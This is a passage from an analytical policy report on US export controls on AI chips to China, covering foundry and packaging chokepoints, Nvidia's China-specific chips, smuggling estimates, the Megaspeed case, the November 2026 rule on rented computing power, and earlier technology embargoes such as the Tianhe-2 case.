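| Singapore company with a Chinese parent, one die | ASE's attestation is enough | A licence only, because the company cannot be approved |
| Taiwanese company with no Chinese links, one die | Authorised, with quarterly reports | The same, but it must apply for approval by 31 December 2026 |

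The third row shows the case BIS wanted to stop. A determined buyer can still hide the Chinese parent, as in the fourth row, and the rule's effectiveness then depends on how well the foundry and BIS investigate ownership.

### Verdict on foundry service

A Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC has no adequate substitute below 7 nm. At 7 nm it can use SMIC, but SMIC costs more, its yield is unknown, and the designer must compete with Huawei for capacity. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best and were produced in much greater quantity. Memory and design explain part of that gap, but access to TSMC is probably the largest cause.

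Enforcement requires little work from the government because BIS can put most of it on a few foundries, which already deal with every important chip designer. The burden falls on small designers in places like Singapore, and it will grow if BIS is slow to process their applications.

Leakage has been rare but very large. One customer obtained more than 2 million dies before an outside laboratory found one by chance when it opened a product. The presumption should make a repeat much harder, since dies of that size now require a licence unless their designer is approved or authorised. Although there are few customers to check, misjudging even one can still lead to a serious failure.

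Huawei took three years to return to phones with a 7 nm chip. Replacing TSMC's current processes will take far longer, because it probably requires Chinese EUV machines, which are unlikely to make 5 nm chips at scale before 2037. Refusing foundry service had a large effect on an established company faster than any other control on production did, and it should stay effective as long as the restrictions on lithography do.

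### Verdict on packaging

Packaging is a weak chokepoint for a government that wants to deny China accelerators. If the foreign companies in the top ten, which earn about three-quarters of that group's revenue, all refused Chinese work, the price formula with an elasticity of 2 would multiply the buyer's effective price by 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. The true figure for Chinese designers is probably lower, since many already package their chips in China. Huawei has assembled hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year without TSMC's help, and its shortage of memory limits it more than its packaging losses do. A ban on foreign packaging might delay a smaller Chinese designer by one to three years.

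Packaging is more useful as an inspection point. The packager sees every die and memory stack that goes into the product, so it can catch a design split between several orders. Checking 24 approved companies takes few resources, but it does nothing about dies that reach a packager in China.

If governments want to restrict packaging itself, materials are a better target than the service. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has nearly the whole market for the insulating film used in the substrates under most high-performance processors. Like photoresist, the film is used up in production, so losing access to it would disrupt even the lines Chinese packagers already own.

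## Finished AI chips

Once a packaging company has joined a processor to its memory, the finished accelerator can work in any data centre that can power and cool it. Restricting sales of finished chips is therefore the most direct way to decide who gets computing power, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. But accelerators are small, valuable and easy to move, and smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

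### Chips designed to fit the limits

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a rate of 600 GB/s for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which does the same arithmetic but exchanges data at 400 GB/s. In 2023 it slowed data exchange on its faster H100 to the same rate and sold the result as the H800. The slower link matters mostly in training, when thousands of chips must share results, and good engineers can arrange the work so that the chips share less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

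In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with one for performance density (TPP per square millimetre). A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to avoid with smaller chips. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a chip a quarter of its size would have a TPP of 3,958 and pass. Its density would still be 19.4, far above the new limit of 5.92 for chips with that TPP.

Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 were just under limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Neither limit covered memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Running the 70 GB model from the section on memory, an H20 can give a single user up to 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 on an H100, despite doing 15% as much arithmetic per second.

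| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
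| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |

China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, these chips could do as much arithmetic as about 220,000 H100s, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

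### The H200 and Blackwell

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews chips case by case if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. For each product, a seller may ship China at most half as many units as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

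The rule treats Chinese companies more strictly abroad than at home. Chip exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, while exports to its data centre in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether sales would resume, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

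Blackwell chips exceed both of the January limits, but a regulation can change as quickly as the one on the H200 did. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block individual licences for advanced chips, much as it can block major arms sales. Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that the chip measures would harm the American chip industry and should be left out. Congress had not settled the matter by early December.

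### Estimates of smuggling

Smuggling grew quickly after the 2023 rule blocked sales of the A800 and H800 to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, expected only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips to reach China that year. Industry sources told CSIS researcher Allen that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Chips typically leave the legal supply chain when an intermediary buys them for a permitted use in another country and resells them. Selling them inside China is legal.

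Epoch AI put total smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the 8-bit arithmetic of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two. Epoch AI combined two estimates:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news reports, discounted them for allegations that might be false or overstated, and scaled the total up for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was 530,000.
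- **Chips on sale in China.** It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median was 700,000.

The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known, which Epoch AI put at anywhere from 10% to 80%. The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those reached China, the total would be about 1.5 million at a 10% share, 600,000 at 25%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

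CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives an estimate, in the same unit Epoch AI uses.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
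| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its second estimate.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country. If the whole gap were smuggled servers, priced as in the largest American prosecution, those servers would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That would be consistent with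 Epoch AI's range, since Malaysia is only one route.

Price helps explain why smuggling grew. The legal H20 cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, while the servers in that prosecution cost about $18,000 from the manufacturer. Even if smugglers doubled that price, their chips cost less than half as much for the same computing power. This comparison overstates the advantage of smuggled chips because many customers bought the H20 for its memory, but a company training models still had good reason to prefer a smuggled Blackwell.

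### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department charged several employees of the American company Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of its servers to an intermediary that sent them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held 80,000 chips. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, in April and May of 2025. A plea deal in a smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, covered 1,776 H100s.

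Singapore has also brought cases. In November 2026 it charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the purchases would total about 7,300 accelerators.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the other large case in Epoch AI's count. By late 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 accelerators. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since the chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

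American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

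Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia is checking whether a subsidiary re-exported hardware. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

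The Megaspeed and Supermicro cases make up almost 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known cases. No court had established either total when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. If Megaspeed turned out to still have all its chips, the list's total would fall by more than a third.

### Licences for five countries

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they file reports. The Commerce Department can add other countries, and it threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against any country that tolerates evasion.

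A licence requirement gives BIS a chance to examine the buyer before the chips leave. That would have been useful with Megaspeed, which American and Singaporean officials inspected in June 2025, after it had imported billions of dollars' worth of hardware. But BIS cannot tell from a licence where a chip is a year later. Smugglers can also move to a country that is not on the list, so if BIS adds countries one at a time, it will be reacting to moves they have already made.

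The requirement also puts honest local companies at a disadvantage. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence, while an American competitor next door does not have to. If BIS reviews applications slowly, American companies could gain much of the region's market for reasons unrelated to security.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would make chips easier to trace after export. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require some security mechanism for exported chips. It could choose periodic inspections or software that checks a chip's location, among other options. Exporters would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm.

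A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server and cannot be in China. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code, and it cannot show who is using the chip over the internet.

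In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the bill, while noting that she has no legal background. Periodic inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The first security requirement could take a year, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Better mechanisms could take about four years, and even then the Commerce Department would not have to require them. Records of every chip's location and user would also be optional.

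These delays matter because the requirement applies only to chips exported after it takes effect. By then China could have several more years' worth of smuggled chips, which the law would not help locate. Random inspections of large buyers could start much sooner and would need no change to the chips, but they would take more staff.

### Does selling chips weaken Chinese competitors?

Supporters of sales argue that every Chinese company using Nvidia is one less customer for Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The best version of this argument is that developers who work on Nvidia chips do not find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, so Huawei's chips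 stay difficult to use.

Opponents of the sales answer that Beijing will replace American chips as soon as it can, whatever Washington allows, and that until then each imported chip adds to China's total supply. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay.

Neither account fully fits the events of 2025 and 2026. When the H20 became unavailable in April 2025, some Chinese buyers turned to smuggled chips rather than Huawei's. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips in about three months, and Epoch AI says smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Few companies would pay that much and risk losing their warranty if Chinese chips worked as well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese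 developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

But the Chinese government did not want every chip it could get. It restricted the H20 just after Washington allowed sales again. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, believed China was also rejecting the H200. Later in 2026 Beijing evidently let some in. Sales in the autumn quarter were $2.4 billion, or 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. That is two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of average quarterly smuggling in 2025.

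The end of those sales may strengthen the case for allowing them. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), one analyst said that companies that had planned to run models on the H200 now have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Another said that Chinese chips could already handle many tasks that involve running finished models. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in saying that controls backfire, but the claim is plausible for that kind of work.

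For now the opponents have the better argument. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can make, so H200 sales to Chinese companies are unlikely to reduce Huawei's sales. They mostly add to China's computing power. After about 2028, when Huawei's memory shortage should ease, American chips could take more sales from Chinese ones. But by then Beijing would have even less reason to let them in, and it has already shown that it can close the market.

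### Verdict on the four measures

Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for running many models, with some loss of speed and power efficiency, but they are much worse for training the largest ones. Smuggling limits the damage from a ban, since a buyer with the right contacts can get Nvidia chips for perhaps double the price. The price formula gave far larger increases for immersion scanners and memory than for finished chips.

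Enforcement is harder at this layer than at any earlier one. ASML sells about 130 immersion scanners a year and knows where they are, while Nvidia sells millions of accelerators through server makers and resellers in dozens of countries. The Megaspeed investigation took about two years to produce an Entity List entry. Location checks could make enforcement considerably easier, but only for new chips.

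Leakage is also the highest so far. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers supplied more than half as much computing power as legal imports and Chinese production combined. The range is wide, but even the low end is about a third more than the computing power of all the H20s China bought before April 2025.

How long China needs to get around a control on finished chips depends on the chip. Huawei's 910C can already do more calculations per second than the H20, so restricting the H20 now limits how many chips China has but no longer keeps it from reaching that level of performance. China will probably need better lithography and memory to make equivalents of Blackwell in large numbers, and may not do so until the 2030s. The control on Blackwell can last that long only if the controls on manufacturing hold.

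## Rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips can rent them in Malaysia or Indonesia. American export law mostly allowed this until November 2026, so renting was the largest legal way around the control on finished chips.

### Why export law missed renting

Export controls were developed for things that cross borders, such as machines, blueprints and copies of software. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly considered that no export occurred if foreign users could run software on an American server but not download it.

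The best-documented case is INF Tech, the Shanghai startup that used Blackwell systems in Indonesia. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 of the chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Indosat bought the racks after finding INF Tech as a customer. PC Gamer wrote that the chips ended up in China, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that Indosat operates them. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

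Much larger companies have done the same. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a November 2025 Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in south-east Asia. According to the article, they leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners, and such training had risen steadily since Washington restricted the H20 that April. The report relied on two people with direct knowledge, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of export controls, one speaker said that Oracle's capacity near Singapore was probably for ByteDance and other clients, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies were also doing a lot of the building there themselves.

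Some Chinese companies may have been able to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad instead of renting them. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether sellers needed a licence to supply those subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said they did, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). From then on, Chinese companies that wanted to use Blackwells outside China had to rent them. The department did not require data centres to stop using chips they had received while the rules were unclear.

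Nobody has published a good estimate of the total computing power rented. BIS did not quantify it when announcing its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Megaspeed, which gives some idea of the scale, supplies Chinese customers from data centres in south-east Asia, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If those customers used most of the 86,000 accelerators that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites, the company gave China more computing power by renting than it could have by smuggling the other 50,000.

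Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam holds the equivalent of 84,000 H100s. That is about one-eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The Batam estimate does not identify the data centre's tenants.

### Attempts before 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia servers. It would not have stopped anyone from renting, and the Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

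The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit power to license remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House of Representatives passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 regulated rented computing power mostly by where the chips were located. It set no limit for the United States and 18 partners. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027, not counting chips installed there by approved operators. An exception allowed small buyers 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) each per year, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Sellers using the exception had to notify BIS before any shipment of at least 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s),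 according to JD Supra.

Large cloud companies from the United States and its partners could apply for a general approval instead of a licence for each site. Companies with this approval could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner countries. The conditions listed on CustomsMobile also required 60 days' notice before an operator moved chips between countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, because a company could otherwise train a model in a permitted country and send the weights to a forbidden one.

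This design would have limited the computing power available to Chinese customers in Malaysia or Indonesia by limiting it for everyone there. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had written it without formally consulting the industry. Partner governments protested too, and BIS dropped the rule.

### The rule of November 2026

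The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is based on the customer instead. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips or servers if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. The requirement also applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country.

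BIS kept its authority over the chip and attached a condition on the chip's use, rather than directly declaring that renting is an export. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it did not wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

Several provisions deal with obvious ways round the limit:

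- **Linked sites.** Data centres count together if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.
- **Later changes of use.** If a Thai data centre buys chips for local banks and later rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **Mixed hardware.** The de minimis rule does not apply, so building a controlled American chip into a foreign server does not free it, according to Morrison Foerster.
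- **Existing services.** Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat than advanced AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. A Chinese company that tries to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia faces a stricter standard, a presumption of denial, so the rules may still favour renting over owning. Much will depend on how officials apply the policy, which BIS did not write. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A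 fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore 12,000,000 / 15,800, or roughly 760 H100s. At the usual eight per server, they would fill 95 servers.

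Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers. Nvidia announced that Rubin, its 2026 accelerator, would perform about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 17,500 × 8 = 140,000. The limit is about 86 Rubin chips, so one rack of 72 stays below it but two racks exceed it.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
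| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 330 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 83 million, seven times the limit. At the price Indosat paid, a cluster at the limit would cost about $14 million. The Batam data centre could serve 110 customers at once, each at the limit.

Such a cluster is still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. The H100 is about as fast, so 760 of them would need around 3,700 hours, or five months. Leading developers now use far more computing power. A run that occupied 100,000 H100s for 100 days would take the same cluster 36 years. Under the limit, a customer could therefore train a model that was strong two years ago but not one that leads today, though better training methods will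 gradually let it train better models with the same chips.

The limit also applies to computing speed, not the total amount of computing, so a customer can rent 700 H100s for years without reaching it. BIS could add a limit on chip-hours, which would require more record-keeping but would reflect the total computing that training uses.

### Ways round the rule

Ownership is the easiest thing to disguise. *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that providers must check for direct and indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Aivres shows how difficult this can be. Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. That stake may matter a great deal, but it doesn't make Inspur the ultimate parent. A Chinese developer could also rent through a Singapore software company with local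 shareholders. The rule covers indirect access, but the data centre has to discover that the software company is passing its capacity on.

Splitting the work between providers may be harder to stop. Ten unrelated data centre operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without knowing about the others. This works well for running finished models, since each site can answer different users. Training one large model across ten sites is much slower, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links between sites are poor. The linked-site provision deals with the provider's network, and is less clear about sites that the customer connects itself.

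Accounts of the rule also differ on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster describes supply to "companies". Under a separate limit for each company, one data centre could serve ten Chinese customers with 700 H100s each without a licence, but under a combined limit it would need one to serve the second customer. BIS should settle this in the final version, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

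The exemption for recommender systems is hard to enforce because the same accelerators can rank videos and train a chatbot. BIS gives online shops and social media companies as examples of users. Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance runs social media, and both reportedly train language models abroad. A provider can tell what the chips are being used for only by inspecting its customer's work, which many cloud contracts and encryption systems are meant to prevent.

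Data centres without American chips matter less for now, because most advanced accelerators from other countries still fall under the foreign direct product rule. A provider could install Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei cannot make enough for customers at home, so each chip rented out in Malaysia would leave one fewer for China. This gap in the controls could grow after 2028 if Huawei's memory shortage eases.

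Data centres in the United States may be a bigger gap. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. If an American cloud company installs a chip in Virginia and rents it to a Chinese customer, the chip stays in the country, so the rental still seems to be legal. American authorities could at least inspect the data centre and order the company to hand over records.

### The burden on providers and the dispute over old contracts

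The rule puts most of the work on companies that rent out computers, which now have to trace who owns their customers, add up each customer's use across sites and watch for changes. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described access to controlled chips as critical to a foreign data centre's commercial prospects. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A global cloud company has the resources to do this, but a small Malaysian provider may instead refuse anyone with a Chinese connection.

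Host governments have been cautious. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies about the impact on business, and that they "do not condone" using links to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. Washington will need Singapore's cooperation, since American officials cannot search a data centre there on their own authority.

Older contracts could cause more trouble. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments with remote Chinese customers were legal. Providers can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS can answer that its May 2025 warning said some cases already needed a licence, particularly where a seller knew that a foreign cloud would train models for a Chinese company's weapons or military-intelligence work. That warning was much narrower than the new rule, and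 providers who rented to ordinary commercial customers have the better case.

The dispute affects compliance as well as past liability. A provider that applies for a licence before February has to tell BIS what it has been supplying and to whom. If it fears that BIS will use this disclosure against it, it may drop the customer or keep quiet. BIS would get better information by promising not to penalise providers for civilian contracts they disclose before the deadline than by threatening them.

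The threat behind the deadline, future export restrictions, is also stronger for some providers than for others. Restrictions would badly hurt a provider that needs new chips every year, but would matter less to one that already has all the chips it wants and plans to rent them out until they wear out.

### What a landlord can do

When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese company, neither Nvidia nor BIS can easily get it back, whereas a cloud company can end a customer's access within minutes. Servicing bans on chipmaking tools also affect equipment a buyer already has, but they take months or years to reduce output. Rented computing is also easier for a government to control because customers can't stockpile it the way buyers stockpiled HBM in 2024. A customer with 90 days' notice can use only 90 days of rented computing.

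A renter can keep a model it has trained even if its access is later cut off. A model with 671 billion weights of one byte each takes up 671 GB, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in about nine minutes. The November rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, so it covers training but not the finished model.

Renting leaves records of who paid, how many chips they used and for how long. Even a provider that cannot read the data can use these records to see the pattern of use. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while a chatbot's use rises and falls over its users' day. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect is stronger here than anywhere else in the chain, but it depends on companies wanting to look. Cadence's sales staff hid a Chinese military university from their own compliance department, and a cloud provider can have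 far more money at stake. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, according to Johnson, and a provider with that much hardware to pay for has a strong reason not to question its best customers.

A licence can also carry conditions. It could let a Chinese hospital company run models but not train large ones, or it could require monthly reports and expire after a year. The H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026) already makes buyers screen their remote users, but those chips are in China, where BIS can barely check compliance. The same condition would be easier to enforce on a data centre in Jakarta, because the operator needs American chips again next year.

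### Verdict on the four measures

Rented computing power is easy to replace if only American cloud companies refuse to supply it. Suppose they provide 60% of what Chinese customers rent abroad (an invented share). With an elasticity of 2, the price formula gives an effective price 2.5 times as high. Renting is a chokepoint only because the chips themselves are one, and the November rule covers providers of every nationality that use those chips. If it covers 95% of the supply, the effective price is 20 times as high. The real increase will be smaller, because Chinese companies can also use domestic, licensed or smuggled chips at home.

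Enforcement costs the government less than tracking individual accelerators, because data centres don't move and providers do most of the checking. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated the Batam site's power at 72 megawatts from satellite images and the site's cooling equipment. At the same efficiency, a cluster at the 12 million limit would need only about 0.65 megawatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary data centre. Finding such clusters would take inspections, accurate ownership records and probably more staff than BIS has.

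Before November 2026, leakage through renting was legal and probably similar in scale to smuggling, though the evidence is too thin to say which was larger. It should fall sharply for companies as visible as Alibaba and ByteDance, unless BIS grants them licences or they use the exemption for recommender systems to cover other work. Small customers will lose little access. As of early December, the 90-day period had not ended, so there was no evidence yet of what providers would do.

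A company that runs finished models could get round the rule within months by dividing its demand among several providers. Evasion is harder for a company training the largest models, which needs tens of thousands of chips at one site or a few well-connected sites. China will have no adequate substitute for those chips before the 2030s. A front company might hide such a cluster's real tenant for a year or two, about as long as the Megaspeed investigation took, but the provider can switch the cluster off the same day investigators find the tenant.

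## What buyers did after earlier technology embargoes

Forecasts of Chinese lithography rest mostly on ASML's history. Older embargoes offer different evidence, because enough time has passed to see what the buyers did. The five cases cover processors, satellite parts, Cold War computers and machine tools, chemicals, and rare earths. Two of the best-known success stories look weaker on inspection, because one replacement was under way years before the embargo and the other still contained restricted parts.

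### Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers

From 2013 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which ran on Intel processors. The National University of Defense Technology, which also bought from Cadence under a false name, designed the machine. The university planned to upgrade it with Intel's next accelerator, Knights Landing, according to Feldman's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017). But in August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence for certain Chinese supercomputer projects, and then refused to grant one, as Intel confirmed to The Register (2015). In February 2015 Washington blocked sales to the university and three supercomputing centres, citing nuclear research.

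Sixteen months later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking published by TOP500 (2016). It ran at 93 petaflops (93 quadrillion calculations a second), almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2, on processors designed and made in China. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* traces the chip to a processor family that was already in its third generation in 2011, well before the embargo. The organisation that developed the machine had no part in Tianhe-2. The embargo did not start the project, though it may have brought it money and political support.

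The university's own Matrix-2000 replaced Intel's chip. In September 2017 the upgrade was about a quarter complete, and the university expected to finish in November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). This was just over three years after the first licence requirement. A Matrix-2000 can do about 2.4 trillion calculations a second, compared with up to 3.5 trillion for Knights Landing. Its memory is also much slower. An early specification reported by The Next Platform included high-bandwidth memory, but the finished boards used ordinary memory that delivered 96 GB/s, according to insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017). Knights Landing manages about 490 GB/s.

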